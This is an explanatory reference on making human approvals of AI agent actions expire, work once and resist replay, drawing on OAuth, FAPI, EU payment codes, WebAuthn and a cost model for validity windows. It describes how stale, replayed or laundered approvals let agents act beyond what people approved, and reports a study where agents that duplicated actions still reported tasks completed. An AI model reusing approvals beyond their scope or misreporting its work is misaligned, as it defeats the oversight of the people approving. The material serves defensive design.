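# Expiry, single use and replay protection for human approvals of AI agent actions

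## How an old approval can authorize a new action

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as sending an email, changing a database record or moving money. Many agent products require a person's approval before a risky action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 production systems, 15 of which rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. Most products request approval for one command or call at a time, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), though some accept a single approval for a whole session.

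An approval is a person's recorded agreement to an action that an agent has proposed. It is stored as data in a file or database for software to act on later, so a program can use it too late, twice, or somewhere the person never had in mind.

### The life of one approval

A small company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. On Monday morning the agent reads an invoice for $500 and proposes to pay it. The proposal is a tool call, which at this point is only text that names a payment function and gives the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. The agent runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, checks whether a rule requires a person's approval. Such a rule can be a few lines of code. A sample in *tool approvals*, part of the documentation for the developer toolkit AI SDK, refuses payments by anyone but an administrator, requires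 a person's approval for amounts above 1,000, and allows an administrator's smaller payments. Under that rule no one would be asked to approve the $500 payment, so this example assumes the company has set its threshold at 100.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes how the runtime then pauses. The runtime records the pending call, finishes the turn, and gives the application a list of the calls that await a decision. The application asks a manager for that decision in an approval request. Because the manager may be in meetings all day, the developer can save the whole state of the run as text, shut the server down, and reload the state when the manager answers.

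Some systems can wait far longer for an approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* offers a pause that can last months or years, and its sample workflow for an expense claim gives the approver seven days to respond. The sample sets no limit on how long an approval stays valid, and it hardly needs one as long as the workflow processes the expense as soon as the approval arrives. The missing limit becomes a problem when something happens between the approval and the processing.

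The manager compares the request with the invoice and clicks "approve". The application writes the decision into the saved state, and the run resumes. Before the payment function executes, a component called the enforcement point has to look for the approval. It may be a few lines of code inside the runtime or a separate server that the agent cannot reach. If it finds an approval, the payment goes out and the payment service sends back a reply, which sometimes fails to arrive.

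The enforcement point often has very little to check. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and concluded, from reading the programming interfaces, that the runtimes store approvals as unsigned true-or-false flags in the state of the run. Such a flag shows that someone agreed, but by itself it includes no expiry date and no limit on where the approval applies.

### What a fuller record contains

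The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* sketch a better approval record. It holds a hash of the action (a short fingerprint of its full description that changes if any character changes), the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later, and a nonce (a value meant to be used only once). Just before the action runs, the code checks that the approval has not expired, that the hash matches the action, and that the nonce has not been seen before.

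An approval's expiry is the moment after which the enforcement point refuses it. The validity window is the time from approval to expiry. With a fifteen-minute window, an approval given at 10:00 is no longer valid at 10:16.

A nonce is a value that a system uses only once, so that each approval differs from every other, even from a second approval of an identical payment. Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary* explains that it is typically a random number so large that a repeat is extremely unlikely. The US standards institute NIST also counts timestamps and sequence numbers as nonces, and says a nonce need not be hard to guess. A nonce prevents reuse only if the enforcement point keeps a lasting record that the approval has been used, called a consumption record, and refuses the nonce if it appears again.

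A message authentication code or a digital signature can protect the record against alteration. With a message authentication code, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the record, and the checker uses the same key to recompute the code and compare. Anyone who can check a code can therefore also make one. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not create one. The difference matters in a dispute, when an outsider may need proof of who issued the record. Kodathala and colleagues concede that the first author's earlier system used message authentication codes, so its receipts could not provide that proof.

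Somebody can reuse a signed approval without invalidating its signature. Changing the amount from $500 to $5,000 would make verification fail, but an unchanged copy still passes when presented a second time because the text and signature are the same.

A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show that it is allowed to do something. In many designs, an issuer turns the manager's approval into a token, which the agent hands to the payment tool. One approval can produce several tokens. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an agent, with its own identifier and history. When the manager closes the chat and opens another, a new session begins.

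### Four ways the $500 payment goes wrong

A manager approves a $500 payment on Monday, but the run waits in a queue because the server is down. On Tuesday the supplier cancels the invoice. When the server comes back on Thursday, the runtime loads the saved state, finds the approval, and pays $500 that the company no longer owes, even though every component worked as its developer intended. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same case to motivate their system in *Beyond Approved Actions*. The application approves marking an invoice as paid, and somebody then puts the vendor on a blocklist. The same update is no longer authorized, even if the invoice itself hasn't changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a request that fits the budget when the agent makes it, but other operations spend the remaining money before the reviewer answers.

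One approval can also authorize the same payment twice. This can happen when two worker processes load the same paused run, and both find the approval and pay. Checking whether the approval has been used does not prevent this if both processes check before either records its use. A single process can also pay twice if the server restarts from a copy of the state saved before the payment. In five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested, one approval let an action run twice when they rolled the state back and resumed.

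An approval can also be used by a session or agent that did not receive it. The manager approved the invoice agent's request in Monday's session. On Wednesday, a different session, or a helper agent to which the invoice agent has passed some work, finds the stored approval and uses it to make a payment. Wang (2026) studied this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 19 or 20 runs for each kind of failure. The working draft, *Approval Laundering*, reports that approvals counted for agents and sessions other than the ones that had received them. For the session case, however, Wang constructed a mismatch of session identifiers and did not capture a real approval being reused in another session. Wang also stipulated the rule that an approval belongs to one session and one agent, as the draft acknowledges, because the product's approval dialog does not settle how far an approval extends.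 The manager in the example could well have wanted the approval to cover the helper too, but nobody asked the manager about this.

The last case is the least obvious because no token works twice. The issuer turns the manager's approval into a single-use token. The agent presents it and the $500 payment succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent gets a timeout and asks again. Because the first token is spent, the issuer creates a second one from the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a $500 transfer as an example, calls this repetition of an approved action under a new token "semantic replay".

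### No attacker required

A slow queue, a second worker, a helper agent or a dropped connection can let an old approval authorize a new action, even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues therefore include harmless retries and duplicate deliveries in their threat model. Wang gave the agent only benign tasks, with no hostile text anywhere in its input, but designed the test environment to expose the gaps and so makes no claim about how often they occur in ordinary use.

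The company also can't count on the agent to mention the mistake, so the manager would probably learn of the second $500 from the bank statement. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that lost replies or delivered requests twice. In 90% of the runs where the agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

A thief who copies the approval makes each of these failures worse. A retrying agent generally stops once it receives a success message, but a thief has every reason to continue and can choose when and where to use the approval. Kodathala and colleagues go further and treat the agent itself as the attacker, able to replay anything it has observed and open any number of sessions. Single use also fails if the thief presents the copied approval before the rightful agent does, because the enforcement point accepts it as a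 first use and then rejects the rightful agent. To prevent this, the enforcement point must be able to determine who may present the approval, and the presenter must prove its identity with something the thief could not copy along with the approval.

### Replay and staleness

The four cases involve two different faults. One is replay, which means using an approval again, or in another place, beyond what the person allowed. Kodathala and colleagues define replay by its results, as one user response causing two executions or an execution in another session. The double payment, the payment from the wrong session and the payment under a fresh token are all replays.

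The cancelled invoice is a different case. The agent used the approval once, in the session where the manager gave it, for exactly the payment the manager saw, but the invoice had since been cancelled. An approval is stale when it still counts as valid although the facts the person relied on have changed. A useful test is whether the manager would approve the payment again if they looked at the invoice now.

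The two failures need different remedies. A consumption record would have stopped the double payment but not the payment of the cancelled invoice, which the company paid only once. A fifteen-minute expiry would have blocked Thursday's payment of the cancelled invoice, but it would not reliably prevent double payments. Two workers can pay the same invoice within a second of each other, and an expiry short enough to prevent that would leave the agent no time to act.

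Expiry gives only rough protection, even against stale approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a token may still be unexpired when the task it served is already complete. The supplier could also cancel five minutes after the manager approves, well before the approval expires. *Approved Too Late* (2026), a study of automated approvals in systems that adjust themselves while running, found that at the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed, depending on which of five environments the system ran in. Those verdicts came from software, so the figures do not carry over to managers and invoices, but the spread is a good reason not to judge staleness by elapsed time.

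### The exact action, and three limits on its use

All of this assumes that the approval names the action. If the manager approves only "the payment tool" or "continue", no one can tell whether a later payment is the approved one. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The approval has not expired or been used, but it must not cover the new order.

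An approval that names the call may still be too broad. If the $500 call directs the money to "the supplier's account on file", and someone edits the file after the approval, the same call sends the money elsewhere. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* measured this problem in 1,377 actions proposed by real language models. Approvals attached to a tool, a session or a set of arguments let through an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of them, while a system that attached the approval to the resolved effect let through none. We therefore assume that the manager's approval fixes the payee, account, amount and invoice, and that the enforcement point compares all four before doing anything else.

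A payment can match the approval on all of these and still be late, a repeat, or made by an agent the manager has never heard of. The approval also needs to specify when it expires, how many times it can be used, and where and by whom. The same issues arose long before AI agents, with OAuth codes and the codes bank customers use to confirm payments.

"Until when" covers the validity window, revocation (withdrawing an approval before it has expired or been used), and changes in the facts, since the invoice may no longer be owed even though the approval hasn't expired. For a single payment, the answer to "how many times" is one, but it is harder to decide what to count. An issuer that counts tokens will allow the second $500 payment, while one that counts payments made under the manager's approval will refuse it.

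"Where and by whom" covers the session, the task and the agent that presents the approval. Xu and colleagues keep these details separate from the identity of the approved action, so in their design a change of session or agent never creates a new approval. The helper agent that takes over the invoice on Wednesday can use only what remains of Monday's approval, which is nothing if Monday's agent has already paid.

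## One-time codes in OAuth and payment signing

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one application access to an account at another service without handing over the password. A company's invoicing application might use it to reach the company's bank account. A manager approves the access on the bank's website, and the bank issues an authorization code, a short string that should work only once and expire within minutes. The application then exchanges the code for a token that the bank accepts.

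### From the consent screen to the token

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the exchange in five steps. The application sends the manager's browser to the bank's authorization server with the application's identifier, the access it wants and the address the browser should return to. The bank checks the manager's identity and shows a consent screen, where the manager allows or refuses the access. If the manager allows it, the server sends the browser back to the application with the authorization code attached to the return address. The application then passes the code to the bank over a direct connection and proves its own identity. The bank checks both and replies with an access token, which the application attaches to its later requests.

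This flow sends a code through the browser, and never the access token, because browsers can expose the addresses they visit. The address that contains the code can stay in the browser's history, and the browser may reveal it to other websites through the referrer header, which tells a site what page a visitor came from. Someone who finds an old address therefore gets only the code.

Hardt's rules are meant to make that code useless to whoever finds it. It must expire shortly after the server issues it, with ten minutes as the recommended maximum, and the application must not use it more than once. If the server receives the code a second time, it must deny the request and should revoke, where it can, all the tokens it has already issued for that code. Internet standards let an implementer depart from a "should" for a good reason, so a server can refuse the second attempt, leave the first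 token active and still comply.

The code also works for only one application and one return address, and the server compares both with the original request before it issues a token.

### Why a second use points to theft

A thief who copies the code from the browser's history can use it before the rightful user does, just as with a copied approval. This works when the application has no password of its own to prove its identity, as with many phone apps. Once both have presented the code, the server can't determine which of them is the rightful user. But an application that follows the rules never presents a code twice, so the second use is a reason to distrust the token issued first.

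In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) updated Hardt's standard after twelve years of use. They justify revoking the tokens on the grounds that this cuts off a thief who used the code first. The legitimate application may lose access too, but the manager then only has to visit the consent screen again.

A reused code may not have been stolen. If the bank's reply gets lost and a badly written application sends the code again, the server receives the same request it would after a theft. OAuth can treat both cases alike because a false alarm only makes the manager click once more. With a $500 payment, a retry after a lost reply should return the result of the first payment, while a theft should be investigated.

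### A secret for each transaction, and sixty seconds

A code can also reach the right application in the wrong session. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a thief who can't redeem a stolen code directly because doing so requires the application's password. Instead, the thief opens an ordinary session with that application and swaps in the stolen code. The application redeems the code with its password, every check passes, and the thief's session gains access to the victim's account. Checking the application's identity doesn't prevent this, because the real application is presenting the code.

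Their main remedy is PKCE. Before the application sends the browser to the bank, it generates a random secret and includes only a hash of it in the request. The bank stores the hash with the code. To redeem the code, the application has to supply the secret, which the bank hashes and compares with the stored hash. In the attack above, the application supplies the secret from the thief's session, whose hash doesn't match the one stored for the victim's session. Lodderstedt and colleagues make PKCE mandatory for applications without a password and recommend it for the rest, with a new secret for every transaction. An agent runtime could use the same idea to prevent Monday's approval from being used in Wednesday's session, even when the same agent runs both.

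Lodderstedt and colleagues also observe that providers very often skip comparing return addresses at this stage, perhaps because the check doesn't look important for security from the specification. An agent developer could just as easily skip a session check that seems redundant.

FAPI 2.0 is a stricter version of OAuth, originally developed for financial applications. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) limits the life of an authorization code to 60 seconds, requires the server to reject a used code, and makes PKCE mandatory. The OpenID Foundation's *Lifetime of authorization codes* records part of the discussion that preceded the limit. The participants knew of no guidance except Hardt's ten minutes, but had heard that several vendors already used one minute by default. Auth0, which runs login services for other companies, still uses a ten-minute limit, with strict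 single use.

A minute is enough because the manager has already decided and clicked, and the browser and the application do the rest. Fett and colleagues set a separate limit for the earlier stage, when the manager reads the request and decides. Before that stage, the application deposits its request with the server and receives a reference to it, which must expire in less than 600 seconds. They note that just opening the link can take more than 30 seconds on a poor connection.

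They also advise servers that accept each reference only once to count the use when the person authorizes the request, not when the page loads. Otherwise, software that opens links in advance would use up the reference before the person saw the request. The same could happen to an agent's approval request in an email or chat message if a program fetches the link to show a preview.

The FAPI profile by Fett and colleagues forbids routinely making refresh tokens single-use. These are longer-lived credentials that an application often receives and can exchange for new access tokens. Hardt had suggested replacing the refresh token at every use, so that if a thief and the application both hold a copy, one of them eventually presents the old one and the server can detect the theft. But an application that fails to receive or store the replacement cannot try again, and replacement adds no security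 where each access token already works only for an application that can prove it holds a particular key. In the rare cases where replacement is allowed, such as a move to new infrastructure, the server must accept the old token for a limited time.

### A payment code for $500

European payment law has its own one-time code. Suppose the company banks in the EU and the manager pays the $500 invoice on the bank's website. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the manager normally has to prove their identity with at least two elements of different kinds, such as a password, possession of a phone, or a fingerprint. These checks produce an authentication code. Article 4 allows the bank to accept that code only once and requires the bank to ensure that nobody can forge a code or derive a new one from earlier codes.

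Article 5 ties the code to the payment, which the regulation calls dynamic linking. The manager must be told the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must match the amount and payee the manager agreed to, and changing either makes the code invalid. The regulation lets a bank use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method. The European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* contains a question about a simple arrangement in which the bank texts the amount, payee and code to the payer, who checks the details.

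If malicious software raises the $500 payment to $5,000 or substitutes another payee after the manager has received the code, the bank must reject the payment under Article 5. If the software submits the code again with nothing changed, the amount and payee still match, but Article 4 prevents the second payment.

The codes also offer some protection against semantic replay. A European bank can produce a valid code only from the manager's authentication, so the manager would have to authenticate again to make a second payment by this route. But the regulation exempts some payments from this procedure, including those to payees on a list the customer has approved in advance.

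Some gaps remain even where both articles apply. Article 5 covers the amount and the payee but not the invoice number, so a code for $500 to this supplier fits any of the supplier's $500 invoices. Neither article sets a maximum lifetime for the payment code or requires a check that the company still owes the money. If the supplier cancelled the invoice on Tuesday, the code could still pay it on Thursday, provided the bank still accepted the code.

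The regulation is looser still for batches of payments, where it requires the code to be specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, this rule wouldn't stop someone from swapping the amounts of a $500 payment and a $300 payment in the same batch, since the total and the payees stay the same. An approval for an agent's batch should therefore list the amount for each payee.

Many companies may never see such a code, because Article 17 lets banks skip the procedure for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure.

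### One-time passwords and WebAuthn challenges

Under RFC 6238, the standard for time-based one-time passwords, the manager's phone and the server each compute a short number from a shared secret and the current time, normally in steps of 30 seconds. The number stays the same throughout a step, so it could be used twice in that time. RFC 6238 and NIST's authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, therefore require the server to refuse a number it has already accepted. The number contains nothing about the payment, though. If the manager reads out six digits to confirm $500, a compromised agent can enter them for $5,000. Kodathala and colleagues point out that such a code works for any call, and that an agent that can read the shared secret can compute valid codes without the manager.

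WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, prevents replay by having the server send a new random nonce, called a challenge, for each login. The manager's phone or security key signs data that include the challenge and the website's origin. A recorded signature from an earlier login won't work because each login requires a signature on a different challenge. In an ordinary login, the signature shows that someone just used the device, but it isn't tied to a particular payment.

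A developer can create that connection by deriving the challenge from the payment. Kodathala and colleagues do this in their prototype, where the challenge commits to a hash of the complete action. The manager's device then signs for $500, this account and this invoice, and the signature isn't valid for any other payment. The device doesn't display what it signs, so the manager still depends on the web page to show the right details.

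Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* describes Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard that deals with part of this problem. The browser shows the payment details, and the party that checks the signature compares the signed details with the transaction it expects. The draft discusses the case of a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another. Gervais, who runs a technology company, regards Article 5 as a precedent for agent approvals and says the lesson "transfers directly". It does for linking an approval to an action, but Article 5 helps less with an approval that waits for days.

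### What one use buys

The OAuth code is a less suitable model for the $500 payment than it first appears. The application may use the code within seconds, but the access token it gets in return lasts much longer, 3,600 seconds in Hardt's sample response. For access that continues for days or weeks, Fett and colleagues suggest access tokens that last minutes or hours, which the application renews with a refresh token. The single-use rule doesn't limit how often the application can use an access token. After the bank accepted a code once, an agent that paid one invoice a minute could make 60 payments in an hour.

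A payment code covers one payment of one amount to one payee. A person who approves an agent's $500 payment expects the same limits, so the approval has to work like a payment code. The agent may also need an access token to reach the bank, but that token only shows that the agent is allowed to use the payment service, not that the person agreed to this payment.

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting each OAuth token to a particular server and to certain actions there. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets the application describe the access it wants in more detail, and Fett and colleagues recommend it where the usual list of permissions is too coarse. With these limits, a bank could issue a token that permits only a $500 payment to one account. The agent could still pay twice with that token before it expired, unless the payment service kept a record of the first payment.

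A token that only its rightful holder can use may still leave the payment unprotected. In DPoP, one of the methods in FAPI 2.0, the application signs a small proof with its own key for each request. The proof doesn't cover the request body, which usually contains the payment details. Fett and colleagues warn that a powerful attacker who obtains a proof might replay it with a different amount or destination account. They list several remedies, including short-lived nonces and signatures over the whole request, but consider them unnecessary for many systems.

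Many agent runtimes treat an approval much like a broad access token. Kodathala and colleagues describe approvals that name a run, a tool or a session instead of the exact call. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight runtimes, and in four of them a component or a stored history could change what the agent executed after the approval. In their scripted attacks, substitution and replay succeeded every time when the approval lacked such a link. They built this unprotected version as a baseline for their own gateway, so the result confirms the reasoning but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in practice.

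Google's *Limited Use Access Tokens*, a guide for developers who put approval links in messages, describes tokens that are closer to the payment code, despite their name. The developer generates a token for one action and one user and adds it to the link, and the application rejects it after the first successful use. But the token identifies the request only by its number. If somebody edits request 123 from $500 to $5,000 before the manager clicks, the token still matches, and the application approves the larger payment unless it separately prevents such edits, whereas under Article 5 the change in amount would have invalidated the code.

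OAuth's procedure for a reused code doesn't carry over well either. Revoking an access token is worthwhile when a thief has had it for ten seconds and could have used it for an hour. Revoking an approval after a $500 payment does little, because the thief needed it only once. The company should still refuse the second attempt, but it should also find out who made the first one and, if necessary, ask the bank to recall the money.

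### Approval on another device

Client-initiated backchannel authentication (CIBA) is the part of the OAuth family that most resembles an agent asking for permission. The invoicing agent's application contacts the bank's authorization server directly, without needing to control a browser, and identifies the manager. The server sends a request to the manager's phone and gives the application a request identifier (`auth_req_id`). After the manager approves on the phone, the application presents that identifier to get an access token.

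The server's reply also contains `expires_in`, the lifetime of the request identifier in seconds. If the server receives the request at 10:00 and allows 120 seconds, the manager must answer and the application must collect the token by 10:02. After that, the server returns an error and the application has to start again. This limit doesn't apply to using the token, so an access token collected at 10:01 that lasts an hour still works at 11:00.

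When the application signs its request to the server, that request also has a time limit. According to Payments NZ's *Authentication Request*, the FAPI rules for CIBA allow it to remain valid for at most 60 minutes. Payments NZ favours a much shorter period where possible, because a longer one leaves more time to reuse the request or tamper with its contents. An agent's developer therefore has to set separate limits for the signed request, the manager's answer and the token.

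CIBA can also carry a short message that appears on both devices, so that the manager can match the request on the phone to the one the application made. The message doesn't restrict the token. To restrict it to one payment, the application can combine CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, a pairing that Kodathala and colleagues count among the earlier designs for approving exact details on a separate device. The bank would then show "$500 to this supplier" on the phone and issue a token for that payment alone. The payment service would have to make sure that the token worked only once.

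People may also approve such prompts without reading them. Gervais reports that NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask users to compare two codes and press "approve", because users may press it without comparing. The time limit can make this worse if it rushes the manager, and a manager in meetings all day will miss a request that expires after two minutes. CIBA lets the application ask for a longer period, but the server decides.

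## How long an approval should stay valid

When the invoicing agent asks a manager to approve the $500 payment, two time limits apply in turn. The first is how long the request can wait for an answer. The second is the validity window, which is how long the agent can use the approval after the manager gives it. Suppose the request goes out on Monday at 9:00 with a seven-day limit, and every approval is valid for fifteen minutes. The manager can answer until 9:00 the following Monday. If the manager approves on Wednesday at 14:00, the agent has until 14:15 to pay.

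A long first limit does little harm in itself, because an unanswered request doesn't authorize anything. A long second limit is riskier, because the facts behind a stored approval may change while it is still usable.

### When nobody answers

Software release tools had to wait for human approval before AI agents did. In CodePipeline, Amazon's release tool, a developer can pause a release until somebody approves it. If nobody responds within seven days, the release stops as if the step had failed, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. Developers can't change this limit, according to an answer in AWS re:Post's *codepipeline approval stage timeout configuration*. Systems Manager, AWS's tool for automating server maintenance, also waits seven days by default, but developers can extend this to 30. GitHub gives reviewers 30 days, after which the job fails automatically,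 according to its *Reviewing deployments* page.

All of these tools treat silence as a no, and an agent runtime should do the same. The manager may be on leave, may have missed the message in spam, or may want to look into the invoice first. If silence counted as a yes, anyone who could block the message could get the payment approved, and so could an agent that asked at the start of a holiday. A mistaken no is also easier to fix, because the company can still pay the $500 a day later, perhaps with a late fee, whereas after a mistaken yes it has to get the money back. UT Austin's slides give the same rule for agents, that an unavailable operator never counts as permission.

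An approval workflow can treat silence as approval if its code doesn't check whether anyone answered before the time limit. Cloudflare's basic expense sample, which has a seven-day limit, logs the approver's name and processes the expense without this check. A second sample, about time limits, includes the check and stops the run if the answer is empty. If the wait does end with an empty answer, as the check in the second sample implies, the basic sample would process the expense after a week without approval.

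Some actions, such as blocking a stolen company card, can't wait for an answer. A company can decide in advance that the agent may block a card if nobody responds within five minutes. The agent then acts under that rule rather than a person's approval, and the record should show this. Gervais warns against describing an action as human-approved when it went ahead under an earlier delegation.

Treating an unanswered request as a refusal delays some legitimate payments, so it helps if more than one person can answer. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a job with several required reviewers needs approval from only one of them. A Cloudflare sample sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, also recommends having a way to reach someone else when the usual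 reviewers are unavailable.

Once the first limit passes, the runtime should close the request, so that a click on the eighth day has no effect. It should record the request as unanswered rather than refused, because the agent may try another manager if the first doesn't answer, but shouldn't simply do so after a refusal.

Once the validity window ends, the enforcement point must refuse the payment even though the manager approved it. The agent must then request approval again and show the current invoice. According to the UT Austin slides, developers should never silently extend an old approval. If a runtime renewed expired approvals automatically, they would in effect never expire.

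### Facts that age before the answer

The data in a request can also become outdated while the request waits for an answer. Cloudflare's expense sample validates the claim before the wait, records the time, and processes the same data afterwards without rechecking it. If the manager answers on the sixth day, the approval is based on six-day-old data. A fifteen-minute window doesn't prevent this, because it starts when the manager approves. The runtime should therefore reload the invoice when the manager opens the request, or start the window when it last read the invoice.

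Delays after an approval can be just as long. GitHub lets a team postpone a job by up to 43,200 minutes (30 days) after someone triggers it. A team that combined a long delay with a required reviewer could start a job on an approval that was weeks old.

### A simple rule for the window

The rule in this part is this reference's own simple model and not a published standard. It compares the cost of asking the manager again with the risk of acting on a stale approval, and uses three quantities:

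- λ is the average number of relevant changes per day. A change is relevant if the manager would refuse the payment after learning of it.
- L is the cost of making the payment after such a change.
- c is the cost of asking again. A manager who costs the company $60 an hour and needs two minutes to check an invoice costs $2.

If changes arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance that nothing relevant has changed after a time t is e^(−λt). The chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−λt), and the expected loss from using the old approval is that chance multiplied by L. Asking again is worthwhile once

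L(1 − e^(−λt)) > c

The window T ends when the two sides are equal. At that point e^(−λT) = 1 − c/L, and taking logarithms gives

T = −(1/λ) ln(1 − c/L)

When c is small compared with L, this is close to c/(λL). Doubling either the possible loss or the rate of change then halves the window. If c is at least as large as L, asking again is never worth it, however old the approval is.

With one relevant change a day and $2 for each question, the results are as follows.

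| Loss from a stale payment (L) | Validity window (T) | Chance of a relevant change within the window |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | about 2.5 hours | 10% |
| $500 | about 5.8 minutes | 0.4% |
| $50,000 | about 3.5 seconds | 0.004% |

The first two rows could both describe the $500 invoice. If the supplier returns a mistaken payment after an email or two, the company loses perhaps $20 of staff time. If the money goes to a closed company or a fraudster, the company loses the whole $500. The window therefore depends on how much the company can recover as well as on the amount of the payment.

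One relevant change a day is a high rate for an invoice, since it means a 63% chance that the invoice goes wrong within 24 hours. A company can estimate its own rate from past invoices by counting how many became wrong between approval and payment, then dividing by the total time all the invoices spent waiting. If one waiting invoice in a hundred goes wrong each day, λ is 0.01 and every window in the table is a hundred times longer, so the approval for the $500 payment stays valid for about 9.6 hours.

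At $50,000 a time limit stops being useful, because an agent may need more than 3.5 seconds to receive the approval and call the bank, and would then have to ask again each time. Looking up whether the invoice is still open might cost only a cent in computing. With c set to one cent in the same formula, a new lookup is worthwhile after less than a fiftieth of a second. For large payments, the enforcement point should check the facts immediately before it releases the money, and rely on the expiry only for facts it can't look up. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a proposed format for signed approvals, likewise requires a system that depends on a current value to check that value again at execution.

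### Where the model breaks down

Real changes don't arrive at a steady rate. Price lists may change at midnight or at the end of the month, so an approval given at 23:58 may be good for only two minutes, whatever the average rate of change. Delays and changes can also have the same cause. An outage can hold an approved payment in the queue, and the supplier might cancel the order after hearing that the company's systems are down. An average rate also doesn't account for someone who waits for the approval and edits the supplier's record one second later to redirect the money.

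The model also assumes that the agent pays as soon as the manager gives the second approval. If the payment goes back into a queue, the risk starts to grow again and the second approval may expire too.

The manager may also miss the change when asked again. If q is the chance that the manager notices it, asking again saves only qL(1 − e^(−λt)), and the window becomes −(1/λ) ln(1 − c/(qL)). A less attentive manager should therefore have a longer window, because asking again achieves less. If qL is no more than c, asking again isn't worthwhile, however old the approval is, and the company needs a different safeguard.

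The model leaves out theft. A copied approval is dangerous even if no fact has changed, so a company may want a shorter window than the formula gives. A longer window is harder to justify unless c or q was wrong.

### How file servers chose a time limit

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used the same kind of random arrivals to choose a time limit for copies of files. A workstation keeps a copy of a file to avoid fetching it from the server at each use. The copy comes with a lease, a promise that nobody will change the file for, say, ten seconds unless the workstation first agrees. After that, the workstation has to check with the server before it uses the copy again.

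Longer leases mean fewer messages but longer waits when something fails, because the server can't let anyone change a file until a crashed workstation's lease has run out. If a workstation reads files R times per second and a lease lasts t seconds, one renewal covers 1 + Rt reads on average, so the renewal messages fall to 1/(1 + Rt) of their number without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 in their system. A ten-second lease therefore cut the messages to about 10%, and by the same formula a thirty-second lease would cut them to about 4%. With ten-second leases, the server's total traffic was already within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never ended, so Gray and Cheriton saw little reason to make them longer.

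A single-use approval benefits less from extra time than a lease, which covers every read during its term. The manager's approval covers one payment, so a longer window only avoids having to ask the manager again if the payment is delayed.

The server also holds back changes to the file during a lease, so a badly chosen term slows the system but doesn't cause errors. But the manager's approval doesn't stop the supplier from cancelling the invoice before the approval expires. An approval is more like an internet address lookup, which Gray and Cheriton contrast with leases. A name server attaches a lifetime to each address, but the address can change before that lifetime ends, and other mechanisms have to catch the error.

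A company can imitate a lease for the records it controls. It could lock the supplier's bank details from approval until the agent has paid or the approval expires. As with a short lease, a short approval window means that a crashed agent blocks the record for only a few minutes.

### Lifetimes in use and on offer

Thallapelly's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. The manager's phone shows the payment, obtains the approval and signs it together with the times of issue and expiry. Thallapelly recommends at most 120 seconds between issue and expiry, and the sample approval lasts 60 seconds. The party that carries out the payment must also enforce its own maximum. Otherwise the expiry time set by the phone would alone determine how long the company is exposed, and Thallapelly regards the phone as the least trustworthy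 part of the system.

The draft provides no way to revoke an approval, on the grounds that making approvals single-use and having them expire quickly achieves the same result without checking with another service before every payment. That is reasonable if approvals last a minute, but it wouldn't be if they lasted several hours. Even with a one-minute limit, a manager who notices a mistake ten seconds after approving a payment can't stop it.

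In *Stop Letting Your AI Agent Forge Human Approval* (Aniketh), a developer describes a small prototype that also uses 60 seconds. Tsipursky suggests five minutes as an example, and the UT Austin slides use fifteen. The table lists these figures beside those for OAuth and payment codes.

| Approval or code | Lifetime | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval from a phone (Thallapelly) | 60 seconds in the sample, at most 120 recommended | Limits the gap between approval and execution, and replaces revocation |
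| Prototype approval token (Aniketh) | 60 seconds | The agent can't hoard approvals |
| Example for biometric approvals (Tsipursky) | 5 minutes | Easier to audit than a permission that lasts all afternoon |
| Approval record in course slides (UT Austin) | 15 minutes | None |
| Expense approval in sample code (Cloudflare) | No limit after the answer | None |
| OAuth authorization code (Hardt) | 10 minutes at most, recommended | The code may leak |
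| OAuth code under FAPI 2.0 (Fett and colleagues) | 60 seconds at most | Several vendors reportedly used one minute already |
| European payment code (European Commission) | No maximum | None; the rules rely on single use and the link to amount and payee |

The reasons in the table concern theft, delay and auditing, not how often the facts change or how much a mistake costs. By the formula, if there is one relevant change a day and each question costs $2, a lifetime of 60 seconds suits a loss of about $2,900, five minutes about $580 and fifteen minutes about $190. A company that uses one lifetime for every payment will therefore ask too often about small payments and too rarely about large ones. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, avoids this by letting a company's policy set a different lifetime for each class of action.

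HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification*, a draft protocol for human approvals, has a "timebox" approval that permits one exact action until a stated expiry. It can be used only once in that time, unless a policy expressly allows more.

### Calls for an expiry on biometric approvals

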